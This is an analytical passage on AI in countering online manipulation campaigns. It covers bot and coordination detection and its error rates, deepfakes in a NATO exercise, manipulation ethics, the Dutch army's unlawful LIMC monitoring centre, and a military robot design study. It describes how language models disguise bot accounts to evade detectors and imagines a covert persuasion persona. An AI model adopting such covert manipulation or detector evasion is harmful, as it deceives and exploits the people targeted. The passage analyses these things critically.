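Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine two opposing teams of people and AI systems, one running a manipulation campaign and the other countering it. In May 2024 ten experts met in Adelaide for two workshops to work out what each team does. Their fields included engineering, psychology, sociology, international affairs and ethics. In the first workshop they wrote the attackers' functions on sticky notes, with the Sydney case in mind, and then did the same for the defenders. The notes were grouped into diagrams, which the participants could correct. The second workshop dealt with ethics.

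Defenders need to know roughly how attackers work, because each step of an attack is a chance to interrupt it. Attackers choose a grievance to exploit, post under false or stolen identities, use fake likes and reposts to make the posts look popular, and watch how people respond. The defending team's three main functions come from the Australian Defence Force.

| Function | What the defending team does | A possible use in the Sydney case |
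|---|---|---|
| Shape | Teaches people how manipulators work, helps to regulate platforms, and watches for events that attackers could exploit | Agree with broadcasters beforehand on how they will check a suspect's name |
| Deter | Threatens to answer with a cyberattack or an influence campaign of its own | None, because nobody knew whom to threaten |
| Respond | Detects hostile posts, accounts and campaigns, then slows or removes posts, labels them, bans accounts or offers a truthful account | Slow the spread of posts that name an unconfirmed suspect, and show the latest police statement beside them |

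The functions also differ in moral risk, and the paper rates detection and bans among the riskier ones. Beyond these functions, the team has to recruit and train people, develop its AI, and form coalitions with other parts of government, citizens and foreign partners.

Van Diggelen and colleagues say that their diagram of the attackers is far from complete. The paper includes no prototype and no measurements, so designers can learn from it what a tool might have to do but not how well it would do it. Their reading of the Sydney case also matters to the design. If a hostile state directed the rumour, the defending team should focus on finding such operations. If people mostly seized on a name because it suited them, the team would achieve more by improving how broadcasters and the police handle the first few hours.

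### From a post to a campaign

If the defending team had been on duty that Saturday evening, it would first have had to collect posts. A keyword search would have required knowing the words in advance, and nobody had a reason to search for Cohen's name before 6:59 pm. Collecting everything about the stabbing would have brought in many posts from frightened people in Sydney. The rumour also spread through Telegram and TikTok comments, so a team with access only to X would have seen only part of it.

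Software would then classify the content. A language model can group posts that make the same claim in different words, which would have shown the name appearing in several places. It is harder to distinguish posts that support a claim from posts that deny it. The next morning Cohen's father sent about two dozen posts defending his son, and a filter that only counted mentions of the name would have put him among the most active spreaders of the rumour.

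Other software estimates whether a machine wrote a post. DetectGPT, for example, makes small changes to a text and uses a language model to check whether they make it less probable. Most changes do so if a model wrote the text, because such text tends to be near a peak of probability, while changes to human writing have more mixed effects. A 15-word post leaves little to change, and *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that such detectors have limited reliability on short posts in several languages. The team also can't judge from the result whether a post is honest, since honest people use AI to translate their posts and people can type lies themselves.

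The team can also examine the accounts. Older detectors relied on simple signs such as follower counts and posting rates, which accounts run by language models have made unreliable, according to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026). Newer methods study how an account behaves over time. One measure is entropy, which is higher the less predictable the next action is:

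*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible action. An account that always reposts what it has just read has an entropy of 0. One that is equally likely to repost, reply, like or move on has an entropy of 2 bits. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) points out that bots often follow repetitive, low-entropy patterns. But a fan who reposts every announcement from her football club also follows such a pattern, and attackers can program some variety into their accounts.

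Software looks for coordination by comparing accounts. Suppose two accounts each share 10 of the 1,000 links in circulation that day. If they choose independently and every link is equally popular, they will have 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1 links in common on average, so 8 shared links would be highly suspicious. After a stabbing, though, people share the same few reports. If only 20 links are in circulation, two unconnected accounts that each share 10 will have 5 in common on average. Unless the software allows for this, it will raise the most false alarms during such events, when the team most needs it.

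Accounts may also behave alike without coordinating. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses the difference between intentional coordination and collective behaviour that emerges on its own. When a British broadcaster blamed the Sydney attack on an Islamist terrorist, dozens of accounts replied with Cohen's name. They may have been working together, or each may have copied an earlier reply. Accounts that do work together can vary their posting times and imitate a community's language to avoid detection.

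If the team finds a suspicious cluster of accounts, it still has to establish who runs them. Public posts seldom prove this. A platform can compare payment details and login addresses, but attackers can rent servers and hire local people. Sometimes the best evidence is a leak. Krewson's description of GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose software generates tailored propaganda, relies on leaked documents that the *New York Times* reported on.

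Finally, someone has to judge whether there is a campaign at all. Suppose 80 per cent of accounts in influence operations have fewer than 100 followers, compared with 40 per cent of other accounts. A follower count below 100 then only doubles the odds that an account is hostile. If 1 account in 1,000 is hostile, this raises the probability to about 1 in 500. Three small accounts that repeat the same name do not count as three independent pieces of evidence, because two of them may have copied the first.

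The analyst needs evidence that distinguishes a campaign from an opportunist's posts or an ordinary rumour, such as whether the accounts had previously promoted the same unrelated stories at the same times.

### How well detectors perform

Published accuracy figures for bot detectors are often too high. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* explains that the usual benchmarks draw their accounts at random. Most ordinary users post little, so a detector can score well by flagging anyone who posts a lot. A harder test would include genuine users who post as often as bots. It would also train the detector on an old election and test it on current discussion, or train it on one platform and test it on another.

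AI-run accounts make detection harder still. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified a network of 1,140 accounts on Twitter, now X, that apparently used ChatGPT. They found it because some accounts had posted the model's standard refusals by mistake. Detectors of AI-written text could not distinguish these accounts from human ones. In 2024 Shangbin Feng and colleagues used language models to disguise bots, which reduced the performance of existing bot detectors by up to 29.6 per cent.

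In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko generated more than 500,000 posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could recognise the posts when the researchers assumed the usual access to the models that wrote them, but did far worse when the posts came from a model that an attacker had privately adapted to sound like social media users. *TeleTwin* cites a similar result, that detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on BotSim, a simulated botnet run by language models.

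In a simulation, researchers know which accounts are hostile, but those accounts behave only as the researchers imagined. In real data, the labels are uncertain and attackers change their methods once caught. A ministry therefore cannot assume that an error rate from any of these studies will hold on its own network, in its own language or a year later.

### A million accounts

As at the checkpoint, most alerts are false when hostile cases are rare. In an invented example, a network has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile. The detector catches 90 per cent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

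| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 alerts, only 900 are right, or about 8 per cent. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, checking them all takes 1,815 hours, or 45 weeks of full-time work for one person. If the ministry skips the checks and suspends every flagged account, it will silence 11 honest people for each hostile account it stops.

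The overall false-positive rate can hide an unfair distribution of errors. Suppose that 10 per cent of the honest accounts belong to one language group, and that the detector wrongly flags 3 per cent of these accounts because its training data contained little of their language. The rate for everyone else stays at 1 per cent. The group then accounts for 2,997 of the 11,988 false positives, or a quarter. The total number of alerts also rises to 12,888, of which only 7 per cent are correct. Someone who checks only the overall false-positive rate will see it rise from 1 to 1.2 per cent and may consider the change minor.

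To make half the original alerts correct, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent without missing more hostile accounts. A second test could help. If it also catches 90 per cent of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's, both tests will flag 810 hostile accounts and about 100 honest ones. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining alerts will then be correct.

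The two tests' errors are unlikely to be independent, however. Both may wrongly flag an activist because she posts 80 times a day. If the second test wrongly flags half of the honest accounts that the first one flagged, 4,995 of them will remain, and only 14 per cent of the alerts will be right. The team should therefore choose a second test that uses different evidence, such as login records if the first test used posting behaviour, and measure how often both tests err on the same people.

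Counting accounts can also mislead, because the 100 hostile accounts that the detector misses might include the five with the largest audiences. People who run valuable accounts have the most reason to disguise them. A trial should report how many people the missed accounts reached, as well as how many accounts the team caught.

### When AI persuades

All this work responds to the worry that AI will make manipulation cheaper and more effective. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate it with "Alpha-persuade", an imagined program that argues with people on social media and learns from their responses, much as AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go. That was speculation when they wrote, but there is now some evidence that AI can persuade better than skilled people. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than debate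 champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This result does not show that a foreign network could change an election, because people in an experiment generally pay attention to what they are sent, while a hostile account must first get noticed among thousands of others. It still matters for detection because an AI system could give every person a different argument in a private conversation, leaving few of the shared links and repeated phrases that coordination software looks for. The defending team could use the same ability to explain manipulators' methods to people, but it would then be using a powerful persuasion tool on its own citizens.

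### A deepfake in a NATO exercise

Military staff are targets as well. In late 2025, two NATO bodies ran an experiment in which experienced planners working through a fictional conflict received accurate reports and analysis along with a deepfake news video. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*, the planners repeatedly disregarded the accurate reports in favour of the video and ordered military action on a fictional region because of it.

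The account comes from Reality Defender, which made the deepfakes, sells software to detect them and concludes that armed forces urgently need automated detection. The article does not say how many planners took part, how many of them the video deceived or what a group without the video would have decided. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much the deepfake changed the decision. Settling this would require NATO's own data. The exercise shows that a deepfake can plausibly mislead a headquarters, but not how often it would.

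It also does not show that detection software is the best remedy. Such software produces false positives, and if it marks a genuine video of an approaching column as fake, planners may ignore a real attack. A headquarters could also require confirmation from a second, independent source before it orders an attack based on a video. That rule would also work against old footage with a false caption, which a deepfake detector would pass as genuine.

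## Values, law and human decisions in countering cognitive warfare

Unlike a headquarters deciding how much confirmation it needs before it believes a video, a team that counters manipulation on social media makes decisions about other people's posts, and most of those people have done nothing wrong. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that this work affects freedom of expression and people's ability to make well-informed decisions, so they want humans to keep meaningful control of the defending team's AI, as they do for weapons.

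### Whom the defending team affects

The people affected in the Sydney case included the student whom strangers called a murderer, his father, who was trying to correct them, and frightened residents who wanted to know whether the danger was over. Journalists had to mention the rumour in order to refute it. Platforms would have carried out many of the defending team's decisions and dealt with the angry users. The team's analysts would have spent the night watching footage of the stabbing and deciding whose posts others could see. Minorities had a particular stake because some accounts blamed Muslims for the attack and others blamed Jews.

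These people's interests conflict. Slowing every post that named a suspect would have protected the student, but it would also have slowed his father's posts. If the team reads closed groups for safety, it may find people planning a campaign, but it will also read what others write about their illnesses. Requiring platforms to verify every user's identity would make it harder for attackers to open throwaway accounts, but a soldier who reports abuse by her officers would lose some of the protection of anonymity. Informed choice is a reason both for and against intervening, because people lose some of it when they believe a false rumour and also when a team they have never heard of decides what they can read.

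Designers can turn some of these values into requirements. Suppose the team adopts the norm that it must not treat a post differently because of the political opinion it expresses. Engineers could test the software on 1,000 pairs of posts in which the accounts behave identically but take opposite sides on a controversial issue. If the software flags 60 posts on one side and 20 on the other, it fails, however accurate it is overall. The test covers only the opinions its writers include, so people from the groups concerned should help write the pairs. The participants in the Adelaide workshops were specialists, but a real design team would also need people whom the software might flag.

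### The risk ranking

Van Diggelen and colleagues sort the functions of the attacking and defending teams into three levels of risk, a scheme loosely inspired by the European AI Act. They reserve the extreme level for the attackers' use of psychological techniques.

Their high level includes detecting hostile posts and accounts, banning or punishing authors, taking messages down, and deterring attackers by threatening to counter-attack. When detection software errs, it marks innocent people as offenders, and wrongful bans restrict their speech. Vulnerable groups may suffer disproportionately from both errors. A counter-attack might fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

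The medium level includes educating users, slowing the spread of posts, offering an alternative account of events, rewarding good behaviour and gathering counter-intelligence. These functions risk manipulation, bias and invasion of privacy. Regulators who act as gatekeepers are also at this level, because they could gain too much power. Labelling is one of the team's functions but has no rating. Van Diggelen and colleagues present the ranking as their initial ideas.

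They advise the team to start with the medium-risk functions and to ban users or remove content only when absolutely necessary. This is sensible for a single post, because an author who loses some readers is better off than one who loses the account. But the team cannot slow hostile posts until it has detected them, and detection is a high-risk function. General education is the clearest example of a milder function that does not require the team to single anyone out.

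A mild measure can also do more total harm than a severe one because a team will use it more freely. Suppose software wrongly halves the audience of 5,000 honest accounts, while human reviewers wrongly ban 100. If the accounts have similar audiences, honest users lose as many readers from the software's errors as they would from 2,500 bans, 25 times the actual number. Banned users also know what happened and can complain, whereas users whose posts reach fewer people may think nobody was interested. The ranking of measures should therefore account for how many people each one affects and whether they can notice it.

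Van Diggelen and colleagues also argue that doing nothing could be more unethical than acting and managing the risks. They say that attackers mostly harm society as a whole, and indirectly, whereas defenders harm identifiable people directly, so moral objections to the defence are easier to find. This is a good point about what people notice, but it does not show which harm is greater. They then call the attackers' behaviour entirely unacceptable, although they had earlier found it hard to specify which of it is morally unacceptable, partly because states have long stretched the limits of public diplomacy.

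A defence against a campaign is better than doing nothing only if it prevents more harm than it causes. If it would prevent 5 per cent of the campaign's harm, it must cause less than 5 per cent as much harm as the campaign would. Van Diggelen and colleagues give reasons to think that the campaign's harm would be large, but they do not estimate that harm, the share a defence would prevent or the harm the defence would cause. *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, a dissertation on how democratic states use their power against information threats, calls for coordinated empirical and ethical work on the subject, and this comparison needs such work. Doing nothing is also the wrong baseline, because a less restrictive response may be available. In Sydney, a faster statement from the police might have stopped the rumour without restricting anyone's speech.

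### When a warning becomes manipulation

Western armed forces increasingly want to build people's resilience before an attack rather than react to threats. Aspenia Online's *The expansion of cognitive warfare, and how to cope with it* describes this shift, which military education leaders discussed at a NATO conference in June 2026. Education is one of the milder functions in the ranking, but a defence ministry that teaches citizens how to resist manipulation could end up manipulating them itself.

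The legal scholar Tegan Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, examines how manipulation differs from other kinds of influence. Van Diggelen and colleagues draw four marks of manipulation from her article:

- The manipulator subverts the target's conscious decision-making.
- The manipulator hides the content of the message or the intent behind it.
- The manipulator exploits cognitive, emotional or other weaknesses in how the target makes decisions.
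- The manipulator obstructs the target's ability to pursue other goals of her own.

A message can have one of these marks without being manipulative. Cohen gives the example of an app that uses peer pressure and emotional appeals to help people stop smoking. It exploits their weaknesses, but they know its purpose and share its goal. A tobacco company that pays influencers to show cigarettes in their posts is manipulating teenagers because it hides its intent, even though the cigarettes are in plain view. Strong emotion does not prove manipulation either. Van Diggelen and colleagues count the emotion that Boikov stirred up as evidence of manipulation, but a father defending his son online may also stir up strong emotion.

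A pre-emptive warning, or "prebunking", shows people a manipulator's methods before they encounter them. For example, an election authority might warn voters that false videos of burning ballots may appear, and explain how someone faked such a video last time. If the authority signs the warning and links to its evidence, the warning has none of the four marks. If it pays an influencer to pass on the warning without her followers knowing about the payment, it acts much like the tobacco company. Van Diggelen and colleagues list influencers as a possible channel for education, but they want the defending team to be completely open about its identity and intent. The team would therefore have to disclose the payment.

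Voters who have been warned to dismiss stories of officials burning ballots may also ignore proof that an official really did it. It is safer to explain how people fake videos than to declare in advance that every video of a certain kind will be false.

*War is a mind game* (2026) argues that NATO's current measures, including prebunking, do not fully address the deeper psychological vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Armed forces might try to address these with AI personas, invented characters that a language model runs, to talk to people in vulnerable groups and build their resistance to manipulation. Suppose a persona called Emma poses as a young nurse on a forum for lonely men. Over three months it chats with them about football and insomnia, records what each man fears, and steers them away from conspiracy channels. Emma has all four marks, even if everything it tells them about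 the channels is true. The men do not know who is influencing them or why, the persona exploits their loneliness, and they cannot decide whether they want this help.

A label identifying the Ministry of Defence as Emma's operator would end the deception about the sender. But people can come to depend on a chatbot even when they know what it is, and some researchers think such labels can make users trust an AI system more. Cohen criticised the first draft of the AI Act for treating only certain groups as vulnerable, whereas machine learning can find the weaknesses of a particular person. If Emma detected that one man agrees to almost anything at two in the morning, it could exploit that whether or not he belonged to one of those groups.

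A persona would be easier to justify if it worked like the app for smokers. People would seek it out, know who ran it, set its goal, see what it had stored about them and be able to stop at any time. It would probably reach fewer of the people most at risk, which is a real drawback. But to approach those people uninvited, the ministry would first need a list of psychologically vulnerable citizens, which an attacker could steal and use to choose targets.

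### Foreign speakers and covert replies

The philosopher Seumas Miller would allow democratic states to do more against foreign senders. He thinks cognitive warfare has mostly been a kind of covert conflict short of war, and that neither the ethics of war nor the ethics of policing fits it well. In his view, private individuals have a right to talk to one another across borders, but a state has no right to use mass media to address another country's population on political matters. He argues that citizens jointly hold the right to listen, so their elected government may ban a channel such as Russia Today on their behalf.

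The joint right is the weak step in this argument, because it lets a majority decide what a minority may hear. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the freedom to receive information "regardless of frontiers". The EU's General Court upheld the European Union's 2022 suspension of Russia Today's broadcasts, but treated it as a limit on free expression that needed justification. That approach is better because it makes a government give its reasons. Miller's argument would also have been little help to the student in Sydney, because Boikov lived in Australia and 7 News is an Australian network.

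Miller is more cautious about removing lawful posts. Platforms could remove them only if they fell below minimum standards, for example by being demonstrably false, and bots or other illegitimate means had significantly amplified them. An independent authority would have to publish its rulings. These are good safeguards for ordinary times, but at 11 pm on the night of the stabbing an authority would have struggled to show that the claim about the student was false, because the police had not yet named the attacker.

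When a state responds to a campaign in peacetime, Miller wants it to tell the foreign public the truth and deceive only culpable people, such as members of the hostile security services. In a just war, he would also allow it to deceive innocent civilians if this was necessary and proportionate. He calls such covert operations cases of "dirty hands", meaning that they wrong someone even where a greater good may justify them. Online, however, a falsehood meant for ten foreign officers can reach the state's own citizens within an hour. Permission to deceive only the culpable is therefore of little use to a team that cannot control who sees its message, which supports the high rating for deterrence.

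### The Land Information Manoeuvre Centre

The Dutch army has already monitored public debate in its own country. On 19 March 2020, shortly after COVID-19 reached the Netherlands, it set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC) at a barracks in 't Harde. According to the official inquiry, Onderzoekscommissie LIMC's *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), the centre was to give the army and civilian authorities an overview of the crisis, but the army also wanted to experiment with "information-driven operations", an ambition it had held for years.

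The first reports covered infections by region and the number of intensive-care patients in each hospital. The inquiry considered this work useful. In April the centre broadened its scope to include arson attacks on 5G masts, the pressure on food banks and whether young people were following the rules. From June it also produced a weekly report on disinformation, including stories about 5G and Bill Gates, and a special report covered a demonstration in The Hague against the COVID measures. The centre produced 87 reports in eight months. Its distribution list peaked at 94 addressees, and recipients included several ministries, the national police and TNO, which now leads the ELSA Lab.

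According to the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, the centre did not set out to collect personal data. One analyst entered search terms into a media-monitoring tool, which processed news items and comments on organisations' Facebook pages and returned word clouds and estimates of public sentiment. But the centre's reports named 50 people a total of 104 times, including politicians, researchers and participants in the public debate, and in some cases included their political opinions. The inquiry found no evidence that analysts had searched for particular people or kept profiles of them. It estimated that the centre had processed personal data on a limited scale, but could not rule out large-scale processing because nobody had preserved the data needed to check.

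The centre's work would have been unlawful even if it had used no personal data. The Dutch constitution gives the government supreme authority over the armed forces, so the army may support civilian authorities only if they request it and the minister of defence agrees. The army sought a suitable request from the national coordinator for counterterrorism, the police and the regional safety authorities. All three attempts failed, but the centre carried on. The inquiry said that the army had deployed itself. Some officers believed they were only preparing for deployment, which the law allows. The inquiry rejected this because the centre had sent reports to outside organisations from the start and had worked on questions those organisations raised.

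Lawyers had raised the problem before the centre opened. In late February 2020, one advised that this kind of analysis required a task and powers that the army unit did not have. Lawyers and policy officials who objected were not on the distribution list, and some thought the work on disinformation was still only a plan until July, when a colleague received a report through another ministry. The minister halted the centre on 27 November, after the newspaper *NRC* reported that the ministry was keeping an eye on the country's own population. She later confirmed to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that there had been no legal basis, and apologised to the people whose statements the centre had collected. In a debate there, the member Belhaj said more bluntly that the ministry had carried out a military operation on Dutch soil under the guise of an experiment.

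The LIMC would have passed a test based only on whether people controlled the software, because an analyst chose the search terms and people wrote the reports. But they lacked the authority to do so. The centre had also moved from tracking hospital beds to tracking political opinions within about three months, without a formal decision by the minister. The moral operational design domain of a monitoring tool should therefore specify its topics, its recipients and an end date. Adding a topic should require a new decision from someone with the power to refuse.

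The Onderzoekscommissie LIMC has some sympathy for the army, which has little room under current law to practise for hostile acts that fall between peace and war. The commission suggests a virtual training environment, new legislation, or temporary postings to the military intelligence service, which operates under its own statute. But it took no position on how serious the threat is, so its report does not show how much extra room the army needs.

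### The law outside armed conflict

Van Diggelen and colleagues say that cognitive warfare takes place in a largely ungoverned space, which may be true of what states do to one another but not of what a democratic state does to its own citizens. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and even then its principle of distinction mainly restricts attacks, meaning acts of violence, so an army may drop leaflets on a city full of civilians. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore use the principle as a moral guide, not a binding rule for posts.

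Outside armed conflict, human rights law sets the main limits. A European government may restrict speech or record people's opinions only if the measure has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as national security, and goes no further than necessary. The LIMC did not meet the first condition, a basis in law.

Data protection law also applies, because a post remains personal data after its author makes it public. Dutch law lets the minister set aside parts of the European data protection rules when deploying the armed forces, but this exemption does not cover preparation and training. In November 2022 the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, objected that such exemptions belong in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation.

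The AI Act adds little protection against an army, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a soldier or a private contractor. If the police also use an army's disinformation detector for ordinary law enforcement, the Act covers that use. If the LIMC operated today and used AI to help civilian ministries plan hospital care, it could hardly claim an exclusively military purpose. A ministry could more easily describe work on foreign disinformation as national security. Even then, the exclusion removes only the duties under the AI Act, and human rights law still applies.

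Cohen criticised the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act because it banned subliminal techniques, which hide the content of a message, but overlooked hidden intent. Van Diggelen and colleagues later make the same criticism, but it was partly out of date by then. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to decide and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A health ministry that ran Emma in secret might break the law if the persona did such harm. An army that ran it purely for national defence would be exempt from the ban, so its design team should adopt the ban as a design requirement.

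### Who decides what

Van Diggelen and colleagues reject full automation, partly because software could repeatedly judge the same marginalised people with no one accountable. They recommend decision support or a changing division of tasks between people and AI, but do not specify who should make which decisions. In peacetime, a democratic country could divide these decisions as follows.

| Action | Who decides | What the machine may do alone | Explanation for the analyst or moderator | Explanation for the person affected | Appeal |
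|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging an account for review | An analyst with a legal mandate | Rank public accounts in a queue and delete unreviewed entries after three days | Evidence for and against a campaign, and error rates for that language | Notice that the team kept data, once this no longer endangers an investigation | Data protection authority or intelligence oversight body |
| Labelling a post | A platform moderator | Add a neutral notice that people have approved, such as "Police have not named a suspect" | The claim, the source that contradicts it and the time of the last check | The same source and time | A different moderator |
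| Dampening its spread | A platform moderator, with a second for posts by journalists and politicians | Slow posts that meet a published rule, for one hour | The rule, the speed of the spread and the number of people affected | The reason, and when the limit ends | A moderator within hours, then an independent body |
| Removing a post or banning its author | The platform under its published rules, or a court | Block exact copies of material that a person has already judged illegal | The whole conversation, the rule and any innocent interpretation | The rule, the facts and whether software was involved | An independent body or a court |
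| Counter-messaging | A named civilian official | Draft a message, but not send it | A source for every claim, and the intended audience | The sender and purpose, in the message itself | A public request for correction |

The one-hour delay is a form of prior control because people approve the rule in advance. In Sydney, nearly 14 hours passed between the first post about the student and the police statement that named Cauchi, so a moderator would have had to renew the delay repeatedly or let it lapse. The rule should also exempt denials, as far as the software can recognise them.

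An analyst who makes the final decision still has limited control if software chooses what she sees. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that a machine may examine some people more closely than others, and that explanations should encourage her to think critically, not merely persuade her. It is therefore better to show her the evidence for and against a campaign than a score. The team could also add some randomly chosen, unflagged accounts to her queue without telling her which they are. If she marks many of these as hostile, she is probably trusting the queue more than the evidence.

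Explaining a decision to the person flagged is harder, because a hostile operator could use the explanation to avoid detection. The platform could state the rule and the facts but withhold the technical signs, which an independent reviewer with clearance would examine. The Digital Services Act, the European law on online platforms, already requires most platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a post. They must also offer a complaints procedure that does not rely on software alone.

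Platforms need staff to review appeals. If a platform dampens 2,000 posts a day, 5 per cent of the authors appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, which is enough work for five people. A low appeal rate would not prove that the decisions are good, because some authors won't notice that their posts were dampened and others won't trust the procedure. Independent auditors could check a random sample of 300 dampened posts. If they judge 30 of the decisions wrong, the true error rate is probably between 7 and 14 per cent, and the platform should publish that estimate.

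### Government, platform or community control

Whoever controls these tools has power over the people who use social media. Van Diggelen and colleagues want users to accept that power willingly. They suggest giving control to a government institution that transparently represents an elected government, to leaders of online communities, or to both. They also suggest letting users help shape how the AI behaves.

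A government has intelligence about foreign operations and answers to parliament and the courts. But many political posts are about the government itself, which may be tempted to see a hostile campaign behind its critics. Democratic accountability also works only if information reaches the right people. The minister responsible for the LIMC answered to parliament, but officials told her about its legal problems too late.

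A social media platform can see login records and act within seconds. It also earns money from users' attention and has a financial reason to replace moderators with software. In April 2024 Elon Musk at first refused an order from Australia's online safety regulator to remove graphic footage from X. Some people saw his refusal as a threat to public safety and others saw it as a defence of free speech, but neither group could vote him out.

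Community moderators may recognise a local joke or insult that software and officials miss. But they can share the prejudices of their group, and attackers can join it. X's Community Notes reduces the influence of any one faction by showing a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Reaching that agreement takes time, though, and a rumour may do most of its damage in the first few hours. Community acceptance is also an unreliable guide, because a majority may accept moderators who silence a minority.

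Splitting the powers would be safer. Parliament would set the topics and limits, and the intelligence services would tell platforms about foreign operations. Platforms would then decide about posts under their published rules, and an independent body would hear appeals and audit the results. This would keep the army out of domestic debate unless a civilian authority lawfully requested its help.

Informal requests could undermine the whole arrangement. An official might tell a platform that a post breaks its rules, and the platform might remove it. The author would then be told about the rule but not about the state's involvement. Officials should therefore be required to log every request, and platforms should tell the author about the request as soon as secrecy is no longer necessary. Both should also publish how many requests the platforms refused, because a platform that has never refused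 one is probably not deciding for itself.

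## Applying the methods to autonomous robots

Military robots are the ELSA Lab's other main case. They may walk through the homes of people they could harm, whereas software that flags posts can do harm from a distance. The fullest public example of applying the methods to a robot comes from TNO, where Van Diggelen and colleagues took a four-legged robot through one round of analysis, design and evaluation for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They did this early enough that the results could still change what the ministry might ask for.

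### A robot dog in a fictional town

The robot resembles Spot, a dog-shaped machine made by the American company Boston Dynamics. It has cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers, and it can navigate on its own and recognise objects in images. The researchers gave it the abilities they expected robots to have in about eight years, so it would not need constant supervision but would handle surprises less well than a person. It is unarmed because the ministry did not envisage arming such robots. Unarmed robots can still cause alarm. Critics of a police robot dog feared that the police might later arm it and use it disproportionately among marginalised groups.

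In the scenario, soldiers are trying to restore peace in Maresland, an invented country, under a UN Security Council resolution. A separatist and terrorist group is active there. An explosion hits a block of flats in a medium-sized town, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims, while another covertly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent a second explosion. Each team has three soldiers on foot and five robots.

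The researchers added five situations that could affect human control: the robot works within sight of the soldiers, works out of their sight, searches a house partly by itself, helps with triage (sorting victims by urgency), or loses its network connection. They had not yet chosen a team design pattern, and they gave the robot no moral reasoning of its own so that the dilemmas would become apparent.

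Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. This gave them a feel for working with the robots and gave the researchers early comments on control. A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop, where they went through the scenario step by step and named the values at stake.

### The value map

The researchers grouped the soldiers' answers into three levels. The mission level covers justice, peace, the safety and health of residents and troops, privacy, good relations with residents, speed and care. The robot level includes effectiveness, accuracy, reliability and transparency. The interaction level covers what soldiers and robots need to work together, such as trust, knowledge, training and clear responsibility.

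The levels depend on one another. A soldier who wants to protect residents needs a robot that recognises people accurately, and she will act on its output only if she trusts it. The soldiers expected this trust to grow slowly and disappear quickly. They said they would need profound trust before relying on a robot's advice that one person needed urgent medical help and another was probably a terrorist. These two judgements are very different, because a heat camera may help to measure a pulse but no sensor can measure whether someone is a terrorist.

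Protecting residents can conflict with protecting soldiers. Soldiers are safer if they wait outside while robots search a damaged building, but a trapped child then has to wait longer for someone who can lift a beam. One participant said, in effect, that troops who wanted to avoid all risk should have stayed at home. Designers who see robots mainly as a way to protect soldiers should take this view seriously.

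Speed can conflict with care. Always ranking one above the other can lead to deaths, although one participant would always put care first. Suppose five robots have to search 40 flats. At two minutes per flat they finish in 16 minutes, and at six minutes per flat they need 48. Someone bleeding heavily in the last flat may not survive the careful search, while the quick search may miss someone under a fallen wall. The robots could make a quick first pass and a careful second one, but a person would still have to decide what the first pass may skip. Van Diggelen and colleagues want humans to keep control over both tensions.

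### From comments to requirements

The study is most useful where a soldier's comment led to a requirement for the next design. The last column below adds a problem that each requirement leaves unsolved.

| What the soldiers said | Requirement | Open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Approving many of the robot's activities would be too much work | Limit communication, for example by deciding more beforehand | Which decisions people can safely make early |
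| They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, and could not be sure that a robot in view was not hostile | Help soldiers know where each robot is and what it is doing | How soldiers can verify that a robot is theirs |
| A robot cannot arrest anyone, and an enemy who sees one will expect more troops | Keep robots and people together | How three soldiers can accompany five robots |
| Covert missions need a robot that moves silently, which may not exist in eight years | Do not use the robot on missions that require silence | What the covert team does without robots |
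| Missions seldom go according to plan | Prepare instructions for likely changes, and let the robot time and execute them | How the robot detects that a change has occurred |

The limit on silent missions rules out much of the researchers' own scenario. Unless engineers make the robots quieter, the covert team cannot use any of the five. This is a point in the method's favor, because the method led to a restriction on use as well as a better interface.

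The rule that robots and people must stay together is harder to defend. With a soldier nearby, the team can arrest someone. But the rule does not prevent the enemy from seeing the robot, and it puts soldiers next to the robot that revealed their position. It also removes a main reason for sending a robot into a dangerous building first. If every robot needs its own soldier, three soldiers can use only three of the five robots. A looser rule might require that a soldier be able to reach any robot within two minutes.

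The prepared instructions shift some judgement back to the machine. If the robot has to leave the building after a second explosion, its software must distinguish an explosion from the bang of a falling cupboard. The soldiers should therefore practise responding to the robot's likely mistakes as well as carrying out the plan.

The soldiers made one good observation that did not lead to a listed requirement. The robot would see from a height of 70 centimetres, compared with about 180 for a standing person. An ordinary table is about 75 centimetres high, so the robot could miss someone lying on it. Designers could add a raised camera, or require a soldier to check a room before the team treats it as empty.

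### How much eight soldiers can show

Van Diggelen and colleagues offer the study as an illustration of early design work, and it serves that purpose well. A group of eight can reveal common concerns but is too small to show how common they are. If one soldier in five would object to a feature, there is about a 17 per cent chance that a group of eight would include none of them. The same people attended both sessions, so the workshop was not an independent check on the simulation. No comparison group used another design, so the study cannot show that the new requirements would improve control.

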